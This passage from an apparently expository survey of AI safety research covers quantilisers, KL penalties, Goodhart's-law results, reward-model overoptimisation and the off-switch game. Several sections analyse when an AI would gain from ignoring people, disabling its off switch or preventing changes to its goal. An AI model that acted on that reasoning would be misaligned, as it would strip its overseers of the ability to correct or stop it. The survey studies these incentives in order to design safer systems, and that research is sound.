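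The bound holds however wrong the proxy is. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody knows which apples are sound, whereas someone who optimised as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad ones.

A quantiliser achieves the highest expected proxy score of any rule that gives no action more than 1/q times its base probability. To maximise the expected score under that limit, a system must give the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until the total reaches 1, which is how a quantiliser works. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, the method suits a designer who can specify a safe policy but knows nothing about the cost function except that it is never negative.

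Choosing q involves a compromise. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides true performance into an explicit reward, which the system receives, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least −k under the base distribution, the quantiliser's expected true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. The following table uses invented scores and k = 0.1.

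| q | Average explicit reward | Largest possible expected loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 100 | −80 |

Here, choosing from the top tenth guarantees more than imitation does, but choosing from the top thousandth guarantees very little.

### What the base distribution has to provide

A quantiliser's base distribution must already be safe enough. If people would cause a disaster one time in a hundred, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could cause one every time without violating the bound. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

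A quantiliser's guarantee also requires the omitted part of the goal to be mainly a cost. If some actions have enormous hidden benefits and others have enormous hidden harms, the two can cancel in the base distribution's average, and a quantiliser might then pick only the harmful ones. Carey proves that when hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, any strategy other than exact imitation can have an expected performance of minus infinity. When hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either full maximisation or pure imitation gives a better guarantee than quantilising.

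Even a good base distribution protects only one choice at a time. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps, and a person would take each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The person would then take all ten with a probability of one in ten billion. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could take all ten with certainty, if each is in the top tenth of the options. One that chooses a complete plan at the start would follow the sequence with a probability of at most one in a billion. But it would be choosing from the best tenth of human plans, which may not be much better than the average one. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps by treating the unknown cost as a penalty missing from the reward.

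The limit that makes a quantiliser unlikely to cause a disaster can also make it unlikely to solve hard problems. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple approximation to quantilising, which is to draw several samples from the base distribution and keep the one with the highest score. With 100 samples, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If that distribution represents good human actions, a single sampled action is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Suppose people would solve the problem once in a billion attempts and cause a disaster once in a million. To make a solution likely, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a billion, but the bound on the probability of a disaster is then 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed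 1.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the intuition that reward hacking takes more optimisation pressure to discover than the behaviour designers want. But it concludes that optimising less strongly isn't worth the lost performance as a safety measure, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution. It is more favourable to short planning horizons, as in MONA, which needn't reduce performance over short periods. How to train a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

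Quantilising has one clear advantage over satisficing. A quantiliser will rarely build a maximiser if that action is very unlikely under the base distribution, however high it would score. This protection weakens as people become used to handing difficult tasks to powerful AI systems, because building a maximiser is then no longer unusual.

Carey tested the method in three simulated environments, training quantilisers to copy the highest-scoring demonstrations.

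- **Mountain Car:** the agent should drive out of a valley quickly, but its explicit reward is how far right it is. Carey used 901 demonstrations.
- **Hopper:** the agent should hop forward without falling, but its explicit reward is how far it leans forward. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- **Video Pinball:** the agent should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its explicit reward is the game score alone. There were 380 demonstrations.

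In all three environments, a reinforcement learning agent trained on the explicit reward exploited it and performed badly by the true measure, and the quantilisers did better. A quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden reward there was never positive. The guarantee also assumes that the system samples correctly from the top fraction, but these quantilisers were neural networks that had learned to approximate it from limited data.

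### Penalties for leaving a base policy

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements, then train the language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for departing from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy P₀ to the new policy P:

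KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(a)·ln(P(a)/P₀(a))

This is the logarithm of the factor by which each action's probability has changed, averaged over the new policy's actions. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

If the system maximises its expected proxy score minus 1/k times the divergence, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to P₀(a)·e^(k·g(a)), where g(a) is the proxy score. This is the formula from the railway example, so k is again the optimising power, and a stronger penalty makes it smaller.

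At that junction, where the proxy gives a crash the highest score, even slight optimisation pressure does harm if all four states start out equally likely. But suppose the base policy rarely causes a crash, so the crash has a probability of 0.001 and the other three states have 0.333 each.

| Optimising power k | Expected human value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.62 |
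| 100 | 0.01 |

With moderate pressure, the trains mostly take the good routes and still rarely crash. When the pressure is very high, the crash's higher score outweighs its low base probability.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their base policy is a random choice among the best uninformed policies. They assume that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others in the real environment. They then prove that, for any positive limit on the information in the proxy, some proxy within that limit achieves more than the contemporary value V₀ under some amount of pressure (Theorem 3).

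The theorem is an exception to the conclusion that a safe goal needs a prohibitive amount of information. But it doesn't guarantee that a given proxy will help, that the gain will be large, or that the designer can find the right amount of optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting a system's capabilities limits the value it can produce.

A divergence penalty restricts rare actions less tightly than a quantiliser does, because divergence is averaged over all actions and can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely. Suppose the base policy takes a disastrous action one time in a million. A new policy that takes it one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves the same, has a divergence of only about 0.08 nats. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can have a divergence of 4.6 nats, but it can't take the disastrous action more than one time in ten thousand.

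### When very large errors are too common

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a divergence penalty can fail for this reason. They define the error as the proxy score minus the true value. The error is light-tailed if the probability of very large values falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

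Suppose a policy copies the base policy except that, with probability 10/t, it picks a response with an error greater than t. This raises the average proxy score by at least about 10, however large t is. The table gives the resulting divergence in nats for two kinds of error.

| Error t | Frequency of such responses | Heavy tail: base probability 1/t³ | Light tail: base probability e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
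| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10 |

When the proxy score is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise it by any amount while diverging arbitrarily little from the base policy. If true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the base policy can't be much better than it.

True value therefore ends up no higher than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the theorem establishes only that people don't get the improvement they hoped for. It leaves open whether the system makes anything worse.

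A penalty can work if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its expected value rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

They don't claim that training with a heavy-tailed error will necessarily produce the bad policies, because many policies have very high scores and training determines which one appears. They consider the bad result likely if developers fix the total divergence at some value, because once the proxy score is very high, making the rare exploits more extreme raises the score more than improving ordinary responses does.

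The same distinction matters for satisficers. Kwa and colleagues also analyse one that picks at random among responses scoring above a threshold. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one response in 1,000, whatever its quality, has 1,000 points added to its score by mistake. With a threshold of 2, the average quality of the accepted responses is about 2.3. It falls to 1.9 with a threshold of 3 and to almost 0 with a threshold of 5, because responses with a true quality above 5 are much rarer than responses scored by mistake.

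Independence matters as well. In another of their examples, the error follows a bell curve when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. All the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero, but almost every response above a very high threshold is a mediocre one with a large error. Average quality then can't keep rising. (Their paper gives its limit as 0, but it is 1, since responses near the top of the mediocre range need slightly less error to pass.)

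Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applied in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings with both models and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a language model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score too highly. Using the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so the exploit wasn't worthwhile.

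This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny share of possible strings. Other rewards may have heavier tails. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed. Capping a trading agent's reward to avoid the problem would make the agent ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### When the harm is unbounded

El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a measure equal to an option's true value plus an error, used to select only the highest-scoring options. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, the selected options' true value rises as selection becomes stricter and then levels off, so stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm.

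If the error has a much heavier tail, following a power law, true value rises towards its maximum as the measurement increases, then falls sharply. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, because beyond some point a higher measurement indicates a worse option. But true value falls only to the average of all the options, the same as it would be without any selection.

A high correlation between the measure and the goal offers little protection here. As a rough guide, with a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

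Harm can be unlimited if the measurement error depends on the goal's true value. In the construction behind Theorem 6, outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, and the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value but a heavier tail for worse outcomes. As selection becomes stricter, extremely high measurements come increasingly from extremely bad outcomes, and expected true value falls without limit. This conclusion is much stronger than the result on divergence penalties, but it requires a much more specific assumption about the errors.

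Such a dependence is plausible. A scoring system that learned from ordinary cases may be least reliable in bizarre ones, and most of those might be bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also argue that errors can become heavy-tailed when a system changes the environment in which people tested it. In their simulation, a recommender system suggests content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have recently seen, and the measure underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the measure and the true goal correlated at 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure had a true value of 986, while the highest true value available was 56,539. They caution that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

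### Overoptimisation and early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). To measure "true" value cheaply, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing many responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

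The proxy score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. The researchers fitted curves to the scores using d, the square root of the divergence from the original language model. When they kept the best of many responses, the large model's score changed by roughly d·(α − β·d), where α and β depend on the reward model. If this curve continues to hold, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Larger proxies generally allowed more improvement before the decline.

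These experiments used language models from 2022 and measured a loss of quality in text, not a catastrophe. Kwa and colleagues later suggested an explanation for the decline. The reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, so they suspect that errors in such models aren't independent of true value, and that responses with large errors tend to have features people dislike. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including heavier tails in the reward models Gao and co-authors used.

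If true value rises before it falls, a designer could try to stop at the peak. Karwowski and co-authors studied this in small simulated environments, such as grid worlds, in *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning* (2023). True value eventually fell in about a fifth of their experiments. They also devised a stopping rule that prevents the decline if the designer knows roughly how wrong the proxy can be.

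The rule uses the geometric picture of policies as points, in which the proxy return and the true return rise fastest in different directions. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between these two directions is at most θ. A change of policy within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction is also within 90° of the true return's direction, so it can't lower the true return. Training can move straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary of the possible policies. It then has to move along the boundary, and the angle between its direction and the proxy's grows. The designer stops training before this angle exceeds 90° − θ.

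For example, if θ is 30°, training should stop when the angle reaches 60°. At that point, each unit of movement raises the proxy return by only half as much as it would in the best direction. Diminishing gains are therefore a warning sign, as they were in the example of happiness and beauty. Because the rule has to protect against every true reward within θ of the proxy, it may stop training that was still doing good. It also assumes gradual changes, so it gives no protection against a system that jumps directly to an extreme policy.

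### Does milder optimisation reduce power-seeking?

Optimal policies tend to keep options open, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that this tendency can also arise in systems that don't maximise. Their result covers retargetable decision rules, which a change of target can redirect from one set of outcomes to another. If one set of outcomes contains several copies of a smaller set, then for most ways of permuting the utilities, such a rule is at least as likely to choose from the larger set as from the smaller one.

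The rules they cover include:

- maximising expected utility, and even minimising it
- choosing each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its utility
- drawing several options at random and keeping the best
- satisficing, with a random choice among the acceptable options
- quantilising.

The table shows what happens across all the ways of assigning a fixed set of ten different utilities to ten options, one of which is shutdown.

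| Rule | Chance of choosing shutdown |
|---|---|
| Maximise | 100 per cent in a tenth of the assignments, otherwise 0 |
| Choose at random among the five best | 20 per cent in half of them, otherwise 0 |
| Quantilise with q = 0.3, all options equally likely in the base distribution | 33 per cent in three-tenths of them, otherwise 0 |

The average is 10 per cent each time. Satisficing and quantilising spread the choice over more options, but they don't make shutdown more likely overall. Picking an option completely at random would avoid shutdown just as often, so the imbalance here comes from the number of options, not from how hard the system optimises. Thorstad's objection that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the options therefore applies too.

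A quantiliser can be an exception to the pattern if its base distribution gives the options unequal probabilities. Suppose it gives shutdown a 50 per cent probability and divides the rest equally among the other nine options. With q = 0.5, the average chance of shutdown across the assignments is also 50 per cent. With q = 0.1, it falls to about 14 per cent, because stronger selection reduces the base distribution's influence.

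A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, so how much safety this bound provides depends on the base distribution. If that distribution comes from careful people who almost never seize control of anything, a quantiliser with a moderate q will rarely do so either. If it is spread evenly over everything a powerful system could do, dangerous actions may already be common in it, and limiting the increase to a factor of 1/q guarantees very little.

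## Goals that are uncertain or can be revised

Quantilisers and early stopping limit how hard a system pursues an imperfect proxy. A designer could instead have the system treat the proxy as evidence about the true objective. This approach drops premise 5 of the catastrophe argument, that the proxy stays fixed while the system works. Whether this changes the system's behaviour depends on what else the system knows and whether it can learn more.

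### When uncertainty changes nothing

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on *Corrigibility*, considers a system that knows its proxy is wrong but not how. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he writes the true objective as U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the error. He assumes that every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite. The errors then cancel out, and the expected true value of a policy π is

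E(U | π) = E(V | π) + E(W | π) = E(V | π)

The system therefore does best by maximising the proxy as if it had no doubts, however large the errors are. Suppose one plan scores 10 and its true value is equally likely to be 60 or −40, while another plan is certainly worth 9. The system picks the first because its average value is 10.

This seems wrong because people know more than the calculation assumes. In Armstrong's example, the true objective is the number of nails that a factory makes, and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. If the error is as likely to have the opposite sign, the true objective could equally well be 2V − U, which is twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails. With invented production figures:

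| | Pieces of metal, V | Nails, U | Opposite error, 2V − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| As many pieces as possible | 10,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Maximising the proxy is disastrous for someone who wants nails but very good for someone who wants the goal in the last column. The two results average 10,000, the same as the proxy. People expect the worse result because nobody wants the goal in the last column, and that expectation is additional information about the true objective.

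Armstrong shows how a system could use it. Suppose the system also knows that maximising the proxy is worse, by the true objective, than some default policy π₀. If π\* is the policy that maximises the proxy, then

E(W | π₀) − E(W | π\*) > E(V | π\*) − E(V | π₀)

The condition requires the error to count against π\* by more than the proxy improves. This excludes more than half of the possible errors, so the remaining ones no longer cancel out and the system stops blindly maximising the proxy. A more powerful system can reach a higher proxy score, so the condition excludes more errors.

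### How much does this knowledge help?

One commenter on the post objected that the condition concerns only two policies. Suppose the factory could also make 9,999 pieces of metal in a quite different way, and that the error for each plan is either +10,000 or −10,000. Learning that the first plan is worse than ordinary production shows that its error is negative. If the two errors are independent, the second plan still has an expected value of 9,999, so the system switches to it. If the errors are always the same, the second plan is worth −1 and the system returns to ordinary production. The system therefore needs information about which policies are likely to fail together. The commenter suggested assuming that *every* policy with a very high proxy score is bad, but added that this might just be a complicated way to specify a satisficer.

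Another commenter gave an example in which even detailed knowledge isn't enough. True utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y share a budget of 20. The world starts at x = 2 and y = 10, with a utility of 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the budget and increases utility to 30. Raising x further reduces y, and at x = 20 utility is only 20. A system could know that the proxy omits one feature, and that utility and the budget are both simple sums, without knowing when to stop raising x. It should keep going indefinitely if the budget is unlimited or y is worth less than x, but it shouldn't raise x at all if the budget is already used up.

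Another problem is where the distribution of errors comes from. A third commenter pointed out that nobody can observe a person's sense of beauty directly and subtract a proxy from it to find the error. Researchers can only ask the person about a limited number of things, and the answers are themselves measurements.

The commenters also disagreed about why people expect proxies to fail badly. One suggested that the world is already unusually good by human standards, so drastic changes unrelated to what people value will probably make it worse. Another thought competition for resources matters much more than the starting point, since a system pursuing the wrong goal takes away what people need to pursue theirs. This commenter imagined people who value only seeing red and argued that even in a world with very little red, a machine that kept all of it for itself would be a failure.

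Both explanations can be right, but they support different conclusions. In the world with little red, people lose the chance of a much better future but little of what they already have. Things can become much worse than they are now only in a world with a lot to lose, which Marklund and colleagues also assume in their definition of catastrophe.

### Armstrong's four conditions

A follow-up, *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019), describes a robot that can stand on a left square, a right square or the square between them. The robot believes there is a 50.1 per cent chance that the true reward is 1 for each turn on the left square, and a 49.9 per cent chance that it is 1 for each turn on the right. It gets no further evidence. Its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever, even though the two possibilities are almost equally likely.

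Over 100 turns, staying on the left earns 50.1 on average. Shuttling back and forth, which looks fairer, earns only 25 because the robot spends half its time in the middle. Even someone who cared only about the right square could accept the robot's rule if they didn't know in advance which square would get the higher probability. The rule would give them a 50% chance of earning 100 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 50, compared with 25 from shuttling.

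Armstrong concludes that people shouldn't unduly fear this kind of maximisation if four conditions hold:

1. The system maximises the average of all the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and not just the most probable one.
2. The ideal reward function is among the possibilities, and the system doesn't give it an unfairly low probability.
3. The reward functions are on comparable scales.
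4. If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the system takes them into account.

Using the weighted average can change what the robot does when a compromise is available. Suppose the robot can also reach a square that earns 0.7 per turn if left is correct and 0.5 if right is correct. The weighted average is about 0.60 on this square and 0.50 on the left square, so a robot that uses it moves to the compromise square. A robot that considers only the most probable reward stays on the left.

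Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure. Learning systems often favour simple hypotheses, and human values are probably complicated. If a system halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit of description, an ideal reward that takes 20 more bits to describe than a crude proxy starts out about a million times less probable than the proxy. If the ideal reward isn't among the possibilities the system considers, no evidence can lead the system to it.

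Scale matters because some rewards can reach much higher values than others. Suppose the ideal reward has a 90 per cent probability and can reach 1, while a strange alternative has a 10 per cent probability and can reach 1,000. A system that averages the raw values, weighted by probability, pursues the alternative, because 10 per cent of 1,000 is 100 and 90 per cent of 1 is only 0.9. If both rewards are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the system pursues the ideal reward.

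Even very mild diminishing returns change the robot's behaviour. Armstrong lets the reward for the next turn on a square fall to 1/(1 + log n) after n turns there. The robot then keeps returning to both squares, however unequal the two probabilities are. If the right square's probability is only 10 per cent, a first turn there becomes more valuable on average than another turn on the left square after about 3,000 turns on the left. Armstrong thinks that much of the fear of Goodhart's law comes from knowing that human values have diminishing returns too. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun wouldn't be as good as one with both.

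If some of the conditions fail, the damage depends on how much the possible goals conflict. A small error in the probabilities changes the outcome only a little when good compromises exist, but can push it from one extreme to the other when they don't. Armstrong worries more about directly opposed goals than about goals that only compete for resources.

One commenter replied that the exact shape of the diminishing returns might be hard to learn, and that getting it wrong could bring back a milder form of the problem. In another comment on Armstrong's post, Shah made the more basic objection that the robot can't learn anything more about the true reward. He wrote that if a system can gather information, maximising its current best guess is almost always worse than learning more first, and Armstrong agreed.

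### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model of a system that can find out what a person wants before acting. In this game between a person and a robot, the robot aims to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

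Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the act is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. The person knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the act is good | If the act is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the act and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A rational person vetoes the act only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a person, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the act is good or bad. Unlike a reward for shutting down, this arrangement gives the robot no reason to seek shutdown.

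The robot gains from waiting only because the person's decision contains information. If lightning stopped the robot half of the time, regardless of the act's value, waiting would have an expected value of −1, which is worse than switching off.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot's aim really is the person's utility.
- The person knows whether the act is good and decides accordingly.
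- The robot is uncertain, and it understands how the person decides.
- Asking costs nothing.
- There is only one decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of further information.

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the act is good with a probability of 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9. At 0.99, the values are 9.7 and 9.9, so the robot would act at once if asking reduced the value of waiting by more than 0.2.

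### People who make mistakes or know less

Now suppose the person makes the right decision only 90 per cent of the time. In the original example, waiting is then worth 4.6 instead of 6, but it is still the best choice. If the robot is more than about 95 per cent sure that the act is good, however, it does better by ignoring the person, and if it is less than about 18 per cent sure, it does better by switching itself off. A completely certain robot has a reason to defer only if the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think ignoring people is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

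They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act worth U, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows and as the person's decisions depend more strongly on U.

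*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises this model's bell curve and pattern of human error as typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. A robot with too much doubt is easy to correct but not very useful, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible to ensure deference.

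A very capable system may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that has code for deleting some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

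| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running old code without asking and asking only about new code. So even an assistant that shares a perfectly rational person's goal sometimes does better by acting without asking them.

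Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that already knows everything relevant that the person knows never needs to defer. Giving the person more information can lead the AI to defer less. Bypassing the person in these cases raises the payoff for both, so the results don't show that anyone comes to harm. But they assume that the AI and the person share a goal. If their goals differ, the off switch may be the person's only protection, and the theorems imply that a capable AI has less reason to leave it alone.

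### When the system has nothing left to ask

In the off-switch game, a system defers to people to gather information, so it stops deferring when it expects to learn nothing more from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose the robot in the original example could investigate the act by itself, with perfect accuracy and without any loss. Investigating would be worth 6, while waiting for a person who is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 4.6. The robot would therefore disable the switch even though it is still very unsure whether the act is good.

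This is harmless if the investigation reveals what people value. But a system that learns about values from behaviour has to assume some link between the two, and if that assumption is false, the system can become confident in the wrong answer.

Suppose the robot starts out 60 per cent sure that an act is good and announces it in advance. It assumes that people never object to a good act and object to a bad one 99 per cent of the time. Nobody objects, so it becomes 99.3 per cent sure and values the act at about 9.8. But the people responsible were out of the room, so their silence was no evidence, and the act is still worth −2 on average. If the robot announces it again while they are away, it becomes 99.99 per cent sure.

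More data makes the error worse here because the robot interprets all of it using the same false assumption. The robot updates its estimate of the true objective using a fixed rule. That rule is also a proxy, so premise 5 still holds, but for the rule rather than the estimate. Armstrong's second condition is about the same danger, which he calls Goodharting a learning process.

How bad the result is depends on the error, as with any other proxy. A slightly wrong model of people might lead only to slightly worse decisions. But a system that is confidently wrong has no reason to let people correct its learning rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

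### Changing the proxy while the system works

People could also revise the goal themselves, so that the system wouldn't have to work out what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this in their model of features that compete for a limited budget. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

To guarantee any benefit, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted feature only as far as it must to raise a feature that the proxy counts. The person then builds each proxy from the features with the highest sensitivity, the ones where a little extra resource adds the most true utility. They prove that, close to the current state, any improvement in such a proxy also improves true utility. The person can repeat this as the world changes, as long as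 the robot doesn't move too far between checks.

In the earlier example of happiness x and beauty y, with the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, suppose a robot that maximised happiness has taken the world to x = 4 and y = 2, with a true utility of 6. Beauty now has four times the sensitivity of happiness, so the person makes beauty the new proxy.

| Beauty y | Happiness x | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
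| 3.00 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |

True utility peaks when the two features are equal. If the person changes the proxy or stops the robot near that point, the world is almost as good as it can be. If the person next checks only after beauty has passed 4, the world is worse than it was before the change. So the same sequence of proxies can help or harm, depending on how quickly the robot works compared with the person.

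The guarantee of improvement doesn't cover how much utility people gain. To guarantee that the world approaches the best feasible state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the robot to keep every omitted feature constant. The proxy then consists of the most and least sensitive features, and the robot shifts resources between them until all the sensitivities are equal. They admit that both requirements would be hard to meet in practice.

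The robot must also let the person change its proxy. In the example, a robot that maximises beauty can reach about 4.25 if nobody intervenes but only 3.32 if the person stops it at the best point. It therefore has a reason to prevent the intervention, though it cannot do so in the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that preserving the person's ability to adjust the proxy is essential, and cite the off-switch game.

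### Learning preferences continually

Marklund and colleagues say that fixing the goal in advance, as their theorem on information assumes, is clearly not the best approach. They suggest three ways for the agent to keep learning what people want. The designer can give feedback while watching the agent work, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn directly from its environment.

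Letting the agent ask questions could greatly reduce the information the designer has to supply, because the designer no longer has to plan for outcomes that turn out to be unattainable. In the toy case where one outcome in 1,000 is safe, a goal written in advance needs about 4,000 bits to make even half of the agent's choices safe. If the agent instead describes the outcomes it can attain, one at a time, and asks whether each is safe, it would need about 1,000 questions on average to find a safe one. Its choice would then always be safe, and the answers would contain only about 11 bits of information in total, because nearly all of them would be "no".

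Asking the designer whether an outcome is safe works only if the designer can recognise a safe outcome from its description, the description is accurate, and the agent waits for the answer. Recognising one may be very hard when the description covers everything that happens to an electricity grid over several years. Feedback after the agent has acted is less useful, because it can't undo a catastrophic blackout.

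Marklund and colleagues don't extend their theorems to an agent that keeps learning, and they leave open the question of when continual updating can prevent a catastrophe.

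## Whether trained systems pursue the reward they were trained on

The catastrophe theorems assume a system that already has the proxy as its goal. Developers can't directly give a neural network a goal. They choose a reward, run an algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters, and get a policy that earned a lot of reward during training. That policy may or may not aim at reward, so premise 3 of the catastrophe argument, that the system maximises the proxy, needs separate evidence.

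### A network that keeps its old choice

Suppose a very small network chooses again and again between two slot machines. The left machine always pays 1 and the right one pays nothing. The network has no input, and a single parameter θ sets its probability of choosing left, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each choice, a simple learning method known as REINFORCE changes θ by

η × (the payoff) × (the rate at which the log-probability of that choice rises with θ)

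where η is a small step size. Choosing left raises θ by η(1 − p). Choosing right pays nothing, so θ stays the same. Over many rounds, p climbs towards 1.

Training stops when p reaches 0.999, and then somebody swaps the payoffs. The network still chooses left 999 times in 1,000, although it now earns almost nothing. Even if training resumes, recovery is slow at first, because choosing left earns nothing and θ can't change until the network chooses right, which takes about 1,000 rounds on average. The payoffs made one choice very likely during training, but the network has no information about payoffs and can't respond to them.

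The same learning method can produce a very different network. Suppose a second network has a memory and receives a record of its recent choices and payoffs, and the trainer occasionally swaps the machines during training. The good machine pays 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent. Each time the left machine fails to pay, the odds that the machines have been swapped quadruple. If the odds start at 1 to 100, an ideal player switches after four failures in a row. A network that has learned to approximate this calculation will also switch within a few rounds, even though its parameters no longer change.

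So the learning algorithm alone doesn't determine whether a system follows the payoffs. The second network follows them because it can observe them and a fixed habit would have earned much less during training.

### Turner's claim about reward

Alex Turner, who was also first author on the theorem about keeping options open, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained systems generally won't have reward as their main goal. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He expected reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever computations led to the reward, and those computations needn't represent reward at all.

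In one of his examples, a person rewards a system by pressing a button after the system puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its responses to those. Later the system might learn that pressing the button strengthens the behaviour that came before it. But if its aim is to clear rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because pressing it would turn it into a system that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish.

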